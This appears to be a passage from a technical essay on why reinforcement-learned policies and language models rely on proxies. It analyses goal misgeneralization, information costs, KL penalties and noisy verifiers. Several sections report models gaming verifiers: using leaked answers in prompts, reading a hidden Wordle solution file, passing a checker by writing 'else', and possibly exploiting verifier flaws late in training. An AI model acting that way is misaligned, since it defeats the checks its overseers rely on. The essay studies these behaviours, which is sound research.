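Reinforcement learning could make starvation worse. Suppose a policy either follows a proxy or overrides it, receives a reward of 1 for the right choice, and overrides in only 1% of the cases where the proxy is wrong. Cross-entropy would push it toward overriding with a strength of 0.99. The basic gradient of expected reward has a strength of only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, because the policy so rarely tries the option that would earn the reward.

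In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied how often a proxy fails in training. *Goal misgeneralization* means that a policy remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In one environment, a mouse is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going there is a proxy for finding it. In another environment, the cheese usually sits on a dish. In a third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and may learn to collect more keys than it can use.

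The researchers varied the share of training mazes in which the proxy and the intended goal required different behavior, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then tested the policies on new mazes where the two differed in this way. They always rewarded the intended goal, so errors in the reward cannot explain the results.

With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, policies kept pursuing the proxy in the corner and key environments until about 10% of mazes penalized it, while 1% was enough to stop this in the dish environment. Policies that failed the test still navigated the mazes competently, but often went to the empty corner or the empty dish.

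We can convert these shares into rough pseudo-costs. If the policy relies on the corner when it is right in 99% of mazes but not when it is right in 90%, the earlier threshold puts the ratio of stakes to information cost between 2.2 and 4.6. With a reward of 1, λ is then between 0.22 and 0.46 per nat. The same calculation for the dish gives a λ between about 0.14 and 0.22, because the policy still followed the dish when only 0.1% of mazes penalized it. We derived these values from the formula, which the maze experiment did not test.

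Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a simpler account of the threshold. If the proxy fails in a share α of mazes and the largest possible reward is 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α in expected reward. A training method that stops within α of the best possible reward may therefore end with such a policy. The account assumes only that training is imperfect. It does not specify which nearly optimal policy training will find, and that could depend on ease of extraction.

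An additional experiment directly varied how easy the proxy, a dish, was to extract. The policy receives the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. In the main experiment, six identical grids marked the dish. With only one, ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy even when few mazes penalized it. Adding more copies made policies significantly more likely to pursue the dish.

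This is the closest existing reinforcement learning counterpart to Hermann and colleagues' experiment. The policies' behavior changed when the proxy's availability changed, even though its reliability stayed the same. The extra copies contain no new information about where the dish is, so a cost based on mutual information would predict no difference. But they increase the gradients for the dish, which fits the learning-order account.

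The researchers also tried choosing training mazes by *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and what the policy earns there. A policy that goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the method trains it on more of those mazes. In the corner environment, every version of the method worked when only 1% of the original mazes penalized the proxy. The strongest version worked in all three environments even at 1 in 100,000, but it required the exact best possible reward in each maze. With estimated rewards, one version did worse than ordinary training in the key environment.

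### Telling the two explanations apart

Increasing the reward in cases where the proxy fails would not show whether the policy relies on the proxy because information is costly or because of the order in which it learns features. A larger reward gives a learner with information costs more reason to study the intended feature, but it also strengthens the gradient toward that feature. Showing the policy more cases where the proxy fails has the same problem.

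Longer training better distinguishes two explanations for why a network relies on a proxy. If a constant information cost is the reason, reliance should settle at a stable level. If the reason is the proxy's early lead, reliance should slowly fall as long as the proxy makes errors that the intended feature would avoid. In the dish environment, ordinary training at first failed when 0.1% of mazes penalized the proxy. After 200 million steps, the policy gradually stopped pursuing the dish, which suggests that the pseudo-cost calculated earlier partly reflected the length of training. But with even fewer such mazes, 1.5 billion steps did not bring ordinary training close to the performance of most regret-based methods.

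Longer training can also strengthen the preference for simple features. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that when a network starts with very small weights, the units that matter cluster around a few directions early in training, however many units the network has. For data with a pattern like the parity of two bits, they found that the bias becomes stronger in later stages. A network may therefore stay with a simple feature after long training because of this effect rather than an information cost.

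Researchers could run a sharper test by first training a policy on cases where the proxy is useless, so that it learns the intended feature, and then returning it to the original mix, in which the proxy is right 95% of the time. If learning order is responsible for proxy reliance, the policy should keep using the intended feature, since that feature leaves almost no error to correct. If the intended feature takes resources each time it is used, the policy should drift back to the proxy. But if it takes resources only to learn, both explanations predict that the policy will stay with the intended feature, because it has already learned it.

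## Is information paid for once in training or at every decision?

For most networks, a difficult feature requires extra resources mainly during training. Rational inattention models apply a penalty for information at every decision, but an image classifier does the same number of calculations for each picture whether it has learned to recognize birds by the birds themselves or by the background. Language models that reason in writing are a partial exception, because a hard analysis can take more text each time.

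If learning a feature has a one-time cost, the feature is worth learning when the learner will use it in enough decisions. If the cost recurs at every decision, more decisions raise the total benefit and the total cost in proportion, so the number of decisions doesn't affect whether the feature is worthwhile.

### The cost of learning a feature once

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the one-off cost by treating learning as compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N training examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels, and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. A more accurate model leaves less to correct but may take more bits to describe. The total number of bits is

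L(p) + N × E[−log₂ p(y|x)]

Here L(p) is the length of model p's description, and the expectation is the average number of bits per label still needed to send the labels given the model. The ideal learner chooses the model with the smallest total.

Suppose a model that uses the proxy takes L_a bits to describe and leaves h_a bits per label, while one that uses the intended feature takes L_b and leaves h_b. Setting the two totals equal gives the amount of data at which the intended feature starts to pay:

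N* = (L_b − L_a) / (h_a − h_b)

A more complex feature shortens the total description of model and labels once the number of examples exceeds the extra bits in the model divided by the bits saved per example. A proxy that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.286 bits to encode per label, and a perfect feature leaves none. If the perfect feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the proxy, it gives the shorter total after about 35,000 examples. Against a proxy that is right 99% of the time, it needs about 124,000.

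The extra description averages (L_b − L_a)/N bits per example. A researcher who fitted a constant information cost to such a learner would therefore infer a lower cost as the data set grew. Paren's results with larger training sets fit this pattern.

Nobody can calculate the shortest description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how much data the network needs. They train the network on a few examples, measure its loss on the next batch, and repeat with more and more data. The estimated description length is the total loss minus the loss the fully trained network would have had. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. They measure each feature separately, on data in which they have shuffled all the others. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on which feature the network prefers when several compete, which avoids the problem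 that many definitions of availability can be circular.

### Colored digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training a small network to sort images of handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the correct label, and its color indicated it 75% of the time. Color leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, so by the formula the network should rely on shape once the number of examples exceeds about 1.2 times the extra bits needed to describe shape rather than color. The network relied on color when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger.

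They then varied how reliable and how complex the features were, and compared the predicted switching points with the observed ones. They defined the switching point as the amount of data at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The predicted values were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. For example, the network switched to shape sooner when color was less reliable.

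This is good evidence that the cost of a feature depends on how much data it is spread over, but weaker evidence that networks trade off bits in the way the theory describes. The measure of complexity is essentially how many examples the network needs to learn a feature, and any learner must rely on something else until it has seen that many. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to the other, while the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues used only small networks and candidate models with no features in common, and real features often overlap.

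More data does not always help. In another experiment, shape predicted the correct label 85% of the time, while color alone was useless because it indicated opposite labels in two equally common groups of images. A watermark at the edge of each image revealed its group, so the watermark and color together gave the label exactly, but the network had to memorize 100 patterns to use the watermark. The network relied on shape when it had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermark and color when it had more. This made it more accurate on images like those in training, but it would fail on images from a new group. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect a learner from relying on complex but unreliable features.

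By the same reasoning, a policy might exploit an obscure flaw in a verifier only late in training, if doing so earns reward more reliably than correct work does. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments involved no reinforcement learning.

An experiment with a language model suggests that the cost of information in reinforcement learning is incurred once, during training. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained a model on math problems whose prompts gave away the answer. The easiest version stated the answer, such as 12, while the others gave an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3, which the model had to work out in one to three steps. The model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps when the answer was stated, and took longer as the hints became harder, but every version ended close to the full reward. If the harder hints had carried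 a substantial cost at every use, the model should have settled at lower accuracy.

Earlier training can also supply some of the information a learner would otherwise have to acquire later. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn later because the network already contains much of the information needed to describe them. Earlier training could presumably make a cheat easier to learn too. Before any reward training began, the few cheats in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data may have supplied most of the information the model needed to learn to cheat.

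### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Some methods for training language models do include a cost at every decision. They compare the policy with a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and subtract a penalty for responses that have become more likely than they were. For each prompt x, the policy π maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory. Without the penalty, nothing ties the policy to its starting point, and it can lose abilities that it had before.

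The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, substitute π* into the objective and rearrange, which gives

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on Z(x), and D(π ‖ π*) is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

This is Matějka and McKay's logit rule with β in place of λ and the reference policy in place of the learner's own average behavior. The penalty makes a policy prefer features that are easy to extract only if the reference policy already prefers them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that two responses with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference policy. Suppose a model starts out solving a task honestly 30% of the time and cheating 10% of the time, and the verifier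 accepts both. At every value of β, the optimal policy produces one cheat for every three honest solutions, although cheating takes less analysis.

Actual training departs from this optimum, partly because it changes parameters that affect many prompts at once and often uses a weak penalty or none. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because rejections on the other problems made that answer less likely everywhere. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, though the runs varied too widely to establish an increase. The difference between the two cases disappeared when each problem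 had its own parameters.

This fits a cost of learning better than a cost per decision, because a learner has to learn a wrong answer that works on every problem only once, but has to learn one that works on a single problem as an exception.

### A reference that adapts

The reference policy stays fixed during training in the usual method. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, examine what happens when the learner can choose the reference too. They consider a reference q that gives the same probabilities in every situation. The average penalty then splits into two parts:

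E[D(π(·|x) ‖ q)] = I(y; x) + D(π̄ ‖ q)

Here π̄ is the policy's average behavior over all situations. The best choice of q is π̄, which leaves only the mutual information. A penalty for departing from an optimally chosen reference is therefore the same as the information penalty in Sims's theory. Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that economists call the resulting problem rational inattention.

Proxy reliance depends heavily on whether the reference adapts. In the example of the two fixes, suppose the tests are right 95% of the time, the reward for a correct fix is 1, and the fixed reference overrides the tests in 1% of cases. Under the formulas, the policy then catches the following shares of the tests' errors.

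| Price (β or λ) | Fixed reference | Adaptive reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36% | 65% |
| 0.35 | 15% | 0% |

At a price of 0.25, overriding is worthwhile often enough that the policy's average override rate exceeds 1%. An adaptive reference rises with that average, which lowers the information cost of further overrides. At 0.35, the average falls below 1% and the reference falls with it, raising the information cost of overrides until the policy stops making them. A fixed reference that gives every response some probability never produces this complete reliance, because the policy also keeps some probability on every response. The threshold derived earlier therefore comes from the adaptive reference. With an adaptive reference, changing the price also changes the reference itself, as *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (2025) emphasizes.

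Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, take the same step for language models. They replace the usual reference with a single distribution of responses for all prompts and optimize it, which turns the penalty into the mutual information between prompt and response. That would penalize a model even for answering in the language of the question. The usual reference depends on the prompt, so a model can keep doing what it learned to do in earlier training, including difficult analysis, without penalty.

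Neither kind of penalty measures computing at run time. A response that differs greatly from the reference takes no more computing to produce than a matching response of the same length, and the penalty applies only during training.

Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, study something closer to a choice between features. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated manager to set workers' pay, with a separate information cost for each thing it could observe. When the cost of observing output was high, differences in pay between more and less able workers shrank. When the cost of observing effort was high, workers worked harder for almost no extra pay. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to use less of particular kinds of information when its reward includes their cost, but not whether policies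 trained without such a cost behave as if they had one.

### Policy compression in people

Cognitive scientists apply the same objective to people under the name *policy compression*. A person's policy is more complex the more strongly their actions depend on the situation. The optimal policy is again the logit rule, weighted by how often the person takes each action overall.

In an experiment in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024), 200 people learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one condition, one key always earned a reward, whatever the image, and two of the images each had a second key that was just as good. On those two images, people favored the key that worked for all three, although it earned them no more than the other. A learner that treated each image separately would have had no reason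 to prefer either key. By analogy, a learner penalized for the information it uses would favor a trick that works on every task over equally rewarded solutions that differ from task to task.

Lai and Gershman also cut the time allowed for each response from two seconds to one. People's choices then depended less on the image, and they pressed the common key more often when another key was better. This suggests that using information takes time or effort at each decision. But the shorter deadline also applied during learning, so some of the effect may have come from people learning less about the images.

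*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* defines a simulated agent's reaction time as a constant plus the information cost of its action. The agent is slowest beside cliffs and holes, where mistakes lose a lot of reward. The simulations assumed this definition, so they could not test it. A higher information cost made agents lose less reward when the map changed, but they also earned less on each map once they had learned it.

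An ordinary network does not respond more slowly when it takes an unusual action, because one pass through the network takes the same time for any action.

### Do shortcuts save reasoning?

Language models can vary their effort by writing more or less reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues measured how much of that reasoning an answer needs. They cut off the reasoning at various points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the average reward at each point. If the reward is already high after a small part of the reasoning, the rest contributed little to the answer.

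One experiment compared two copies of a model trained on the same math problems. One copy's prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number, and that copy learned to use it. It could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while the copy trained without the hints needed nearly all of its own. But the total length of the reasoning changed in much the same way for both copies during training, so the shortcut saved no computing even though the answer depended on less of the reasoning.

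We would expect this from a reward that doesn't depend on length. The policy was not rewarded for saving effort, and its low effort was a side effect of having the answer in the prompt. One smaller model did stop writing out its reasoning altogether, on a programming task where the verifier accepted any program that contained the word "else". The measure can also misclassify an easy problem as a shortcut, because a model that solves a problem immediately may keep writing anyway.

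*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's explanations fell from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when researchers rewarded it only for the correct final label. The researchers regard this as a shortcut to the label. However, they also adjusted the training algorithm to reduce a bias related to length, so the reward alone may not have caused the shortening.

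The effort of finding a shortcut matters when a model has to repeat the search each time. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The researchers hid the file at six levels of difficulty, from plain sight to an encrypted copy deep in a maze of folders. The models cheated less often as the file became harder to reach. Two cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. This resembles a cost at each decision, but a model that searches and fails produces the same result as one that decides the search isn't worth it. More effort can also help a model find shortcuts, as it seems to have done for GPT-5-mini in Helff and colleagues' test.

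### Charging for length

Developers often want shorter reasoning, and some subtract a *length penalty* from the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version in which a correct response earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0, where ℓ is the length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and γ is a small constant. This penalty applies at every decision and, unlike mutual information, rises with the work an answer takes, at least when the model does that work in writing.

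A length penalty could make a proxy more attractive. Suppose γ is 0.0001 per token and a policy can follow a proxy that is right 95% of the time in 100 tokens. Its expected reward is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. A full analysis that is always right earns more only if it takes fewer than about 595 tokens. Without the penalty, the analysis would earn more at any length. If the proxy is right 99% of the time, the analysis must take fewer than about 199 tokens to earn more.

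No published study appears to have tested this prediction by varying the length penalty and measuring how often a policy uses a known shortcut. The nearest evidence concerns accuracy. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes a method that rewarded short reasoning and eventually led a model to write none. The model's performance was stable for the first 200 training steps, then declined as its responses kept getting shorter. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance. However, a model that skips its reasoning may be guessing rather than relying on a proxy.

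*HMPO* (2026) multiplies the reward for accuracy by the reward for brevity, so a wrong answer gets no reward however short it is. This discourages short, wrong answers only to the extent that the verifier can recognize them. A brief response that exploits a flaw in the verifier would still get both rewards.

Another objection to a length penalty is that it penalizes an essential step of reasoning as much as filler of the same length, which *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) compares to a flat tax. The paper proposes penalizing the information in the reasoning instead, which brings the penalty closer to Sims's information cost. That should discourage padding, but it would still heavily penalize a necessary analysis that contained a lot of information.

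The effect of a length penalty also depends on what the model learned before. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same penalty to two versions of a model, one from early in pretraining and one from much later. The later version became both accurate and fast. The earlier one failed because it had not yet learned to reach correct answers in responses of medium length. A penalty at every decision can therefore shift a model toward a shorter method only if the model has already done the one-time work of learning that method. If the only short method it has learned is a proxy, the penalty would presumably push it toward the proxy.

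## Does random reward noise push a learner toward the proxy?

Random reward noise should push a learner toward the proxy if using information takes resources at every decision, because incorrect rewards shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong responses. If information takes resources only once, during training, noise should only delay the learner's move from the proxy to the intended feature. Experiments on language models mostly fit a delay, but they measured accuracy, not reliance on a proxy.

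A *random reward error* is a wrong reward whose probability depends on no property of the response except whether it is correct. A policy cannot learn to trigger such errors, though it can learn to trigger errors that depend on another property of the response.

### Noise that averages zero

The simplest kind of noise adds a random amount to every reward, for example 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Rational inattention predicts that this changes nothing, because the noise affects neither expected reward nor the cost of information.

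This prediction assumes that the learner is risk-neutral, so only the average reward matters, and that it knows the average reward for each response. A policy in training may behave differently because it has to estimate those averages from a limited number of noisy samples.

### Wrong verdicts reduce the stakes

A verifier that only accepts or rejects makes another kind of error. It can reject a correct response, a *false negative*, or accept a wrong one, a *false positive*. *Youden's index* combines the two rates:

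J = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

If an accepted response earns r, a correct response earns r(1 − false negative rate) on average, and a wrong one earns r times the false positive rate. The difference is rJ. Random errors therefore reduce the stakes from r to rJ, and the learner in the example of the two fixes ignores the intended feature whenever

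ln(p/(1 − p)) ≥ rJ/λ

As before, p is the probability that the visible tests favor the correct fix. With r = 1, λ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, the left side is 2.944, so the learner stops analyzing the fixes once J falls below 0.25 × 2.944 = 0.736. If the verifier flips right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, J is 1 minus twice that rate, so the learner stops when the verifier flips more than 13.2% of verdicts.

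| Share of verdicts flipped | J | True accuracy | Share of the proxy's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98.2% | 65% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 97.3% | 48% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 96.1% | 23% |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | 95.3% | 5% |
| 15% | 0.70 | 95.0% | 0 |

These figures follow from the formula, and no published study appears to have tested them. In the model, flipping verdicts has the same effect as raising the information cost from λ to λ/J, so multiplying the reward by 1/J would undo it. False positives and false negatives do equal harm because only the difference in average reward matters. A learner with a fixed capacity would not respond to the errors while J is positive, because the same plan would still earn the most.

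### A delay if learning has a one-time cost

The description-length model that Marty and colleagues tested makes a different prediction. In a two-choice task, a flipped verdict has the same effect as a flipped label. Suppose the proxy is right 90% of the time, the intended feature is always right, and the intended feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the proxy.

Without noise, each label takes 0.469 bits to encode given the proxy and none given the intended feature. The intended feature therefore gives the shorter total description after about 2,100 examples (1,000/0.469).

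If noise flips 20% of the labels, the intended feature matches the label 80% of the time and leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty per label. The proxy matches it 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and leaves 0.827 bits. The intended feature saves only 0.105 bits per label, so the learner needs about 9,500 examples to favor it, 4.5 times as many as without noise. If noise flips 40% of the labels, the learner needs about 95,000.

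The required number of examples grows quickly but stays finite as long as J is positive, so a learner with enough data always stops using the proxy. A learner with only 5,000 examples would use the intended feature if there were no noise, but would use the proxy if 20% of rewards were flipped.

Gradient starvation also predicts that random label noise slows the learning of both features without changing the proxy's relative advantage. When 20% of labels are flipped and confidence in the proxy is lowered to match, the average push toward the intended feature in the earlier calculation falls from 0.5 to 0.3 at the start of training, and from 0.095 to 0.057 once the network has learned the 95% proxy. Each value is multiplied by the same factor, J = 0.6.

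### Does noise change the endpoint or only the speed?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this question for *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method of training language models with a verifier. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

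Suppose a share b of the policy's responses to a prompt is wrong. After this normalization, correct responses score J/σ higher than wrong ones on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong responses changes at the rate

db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, b always falls, and it approaches zero however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues summarize the case of positive J as "rate, not fate".

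Their model has no information cost. Rational inattention makes the same prediction when λ is zero, because rJ/λ is then infinite for any positive J. The two theories' predictions differ only if something in training acts like an information cost.

The change in speed can be large. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. But they show that late in training, the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to 1/t if the verifier makes any false negatives, and to 1/t² if it makes none. Cutting that share to a hundredth of its value then requires t to grow 100-fold with false negatives and 10-fold without them.

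The formula also implies that noise weakens the training signal most on problems the policy rarely solves. If the policy solves a problem half the time, flipping 20% of verdicts reduces the normalized gap between correct and wrong responses to 60% of its noise-free value. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, the gap falls to 31%. A policy that relies on a proxy rarely solves the problems on which the proxy fails, so noise should most weaken the signal from the problems that could teach it to use the intended feature.

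To test their theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems for two passes. They used no penalty for moving away from the reference policy and averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Share of the noise-free gain |
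|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | Accuracy fell |

The gain from training was roughly proportional to J. Noise could produce this pattern by slowing learning or by lowering the level at which learning stops. Rad and colleagues trained for only 1,410 steps and say they are agnostic about where accuracy would have settled.

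At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which contradicts the prediction that they are interchangeable. Rad and colleagues' formula may explain this. When most responses are wrong, rewards vary less if the verifier makes only false negatives, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation enlarges the signal. At the model's starting accuracy, learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

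The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues think response length may have contributed, because failing models can write longer responses, and the training software gives zero reward to any response it cuts off.

### Errors in whole groups and in single responses

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model could still learn with far more noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems, again without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and reversed the reward for every response to a random share of the questions. Before training, the model scored about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its best score was 75.85% without noise and 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions. Training collapsed at 50%, where the reward carries no information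 about correctness.

Reversing the reward on 40% of questions gives a J of 0.2, yet the model made 95% of the noise-free gain. A constant information penalty can't easily explain this. If training imposed a fixed penalty per nat of departure from the original model, the log odds of a correct answer would rise in proportion to J. They rose by 4.1 without noise, and a fifth of that would have brought accuracy to only about 11%. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard, and the predicted loss would be smaller if ordinary training had raised the odds on most problems much further than necessary. Even then, it would be hard to account for the whole gap between 11% and the observed 72%.

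Lv and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when they reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. J was still 0.4, so neither slower learning nor a higher effective price explains the drop. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. In Paren's parity tasks, some architectures also tolerated noise better than others.

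Reversing all the rewards for a question may be an unusually mild form of noise. Lv and colleagues argue the opposite, that errors in single responses only make rewards sparser and hardly affect the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of noise directly. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and rewarded the share of tests passed. The table gives the best score on new problems for each way of flipping 10% of results.

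| What the error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group of responses | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by a group lowered the score by at most 1.4 points, while errors in single responses lowered it by 3 to 4.6 points. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. But the differences do not fit the rational inattention model, which predicts the same behavior in all four cases because the average reward of each response is the same.

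Plesner and colleagues explain the difference through GRPO's normalization. Reversing a whole group's rewards exactly reverses the direction of the update. If this happens 10% of the time, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its usual size. When all the responses in a group are equally good, reversing their rewards leaves those rewards equal and produces no update.

Misjudging a single response can change which responses look best. If all eight responses in a group are correct and the verifier misjudges each with probability 10%, it misjudges at least one of them 57% of the time. Training then makes the misjudged responses less likely, even though they are correct. These updates cancel out over many groups, but a short training run may have too few groups for that.

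When Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups at higher rates, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the noise-free score at rates up to 20%, fell 2 points below it at 30%, and fell much further at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The reward also included a penalty for badly formatted answers that the noise did not affect, so the models always had some reliable feedback.

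### A test of noise that averages zero

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found much larger losses. They flipped the rewards of individual responses, with false negatives always 10 percentage points more common than false positives. They also tried correcting each reward by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing the result by J. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average, so the remaining noise has a mean of zero.

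Most of the experiments used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In this version, subtracting a constant from every reward has no effect, so the correction amounts to multiplying the reward by 1/J. Applying it therefore directly tests whether restoring the stakes undoes the effect of random errors. The table shows selected results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the harder MATH problems.

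| Model and problems | J | Accuracy without noise | With noise | With noise and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

Noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Multiplying the reward by 1/J raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons of this kind, as the rational inattention model predicts. The model also predicts that this correction will recover all the lost accuracy, but when the noise was heavy, it usually recovered only a small part. With Qwen3-4B at J = 0.3, for example, it recovered about a quarter.

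The prediction that zero-mean noise is harmless therefore fails for these policies, probably because it depends on the learner knowing the average reward of each response. Dividing by a J of 0.1 multiplies both the difference in reward between correct and wrong responses and the random variation by ten. A policy that learns from a limited number of samples therefore has as much trouble telling correct responses from wrong ones as before.

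The improvement is not clear evidence of an information cost either. El Mansouri and colleagues included a penalty for leaving the reference policy in training, and a larger reward also reduces the relative weight of that penalty. The results also vary in ways that J does not explain. Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly higher at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7, and all the experiments used the same random seed, so chance may account for some of the differences.

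### A penalty or a limited budget

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. They also found that such errors lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They think this explains why El Mansouri and colleagues found large losses even though Rad and colleagues' theory predicts full recovery.

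The theory supports this explanation. Rad and colleagues showed that with such a penalty, the share of wrong responses settles at a level that depends on J and lies between 0 and 1. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that noise lowers the accuracy at which training with a penalty settles.

Extended to proxies, this explanation predicts that random errors will permanently increase reliance on the proxy when there is a continuing penalty for departing from it. The increase should be temporary when training merely ends too soon. This prediction is an inference from the formulas and the accuracy results.

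The effect of noise depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In the earlier example of a fixed reference policy with β = 0.25, flipping 20% of verdicts lowers the share of the tests' errors that the policy catches from 36% to 10%. El Mansouri and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives a share above 99% even at J = 0.1. Their penalty was therefore probably too weak to explain a loss of 30 points.

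Training length is a more likely cause. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K for 50 steps. Under the same three levels of noise, the model was 6 to 9 points more accurate after ten full passes through the data than after 50 steps. So learning under noise was still far from complete at 50 steps, though this does not show whether ten passes were enough.

Another possible cause is that the main experiments left out *clipping*, a standard limit on how far each update can change the policy. In the 50-step experiment, two common forms of clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues did not run this comparison without noise, so clipping may have helped for reasons unrelated to reward errors.

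Lv and colleagues' results with Qwen fit the explanation, since they used no penalty and trained until accuracy leveled off. But they also reversed rewards for whole questions, which Plesner and colleagues found less harmful. A clearer test would vary the penalty and the length of training separately, with the same model and kind of error.

### Accuracy can hide a move to the proxy

None of these training experiments measured whether noise made a policy rely more on a proxy, and accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. In the example of the two fixes, flipping 15% of verdicts makes the learner rely completely on the proxy but lowers its accuracy by only 3.2 points. Plesner and colleagues' confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss nearly that large.

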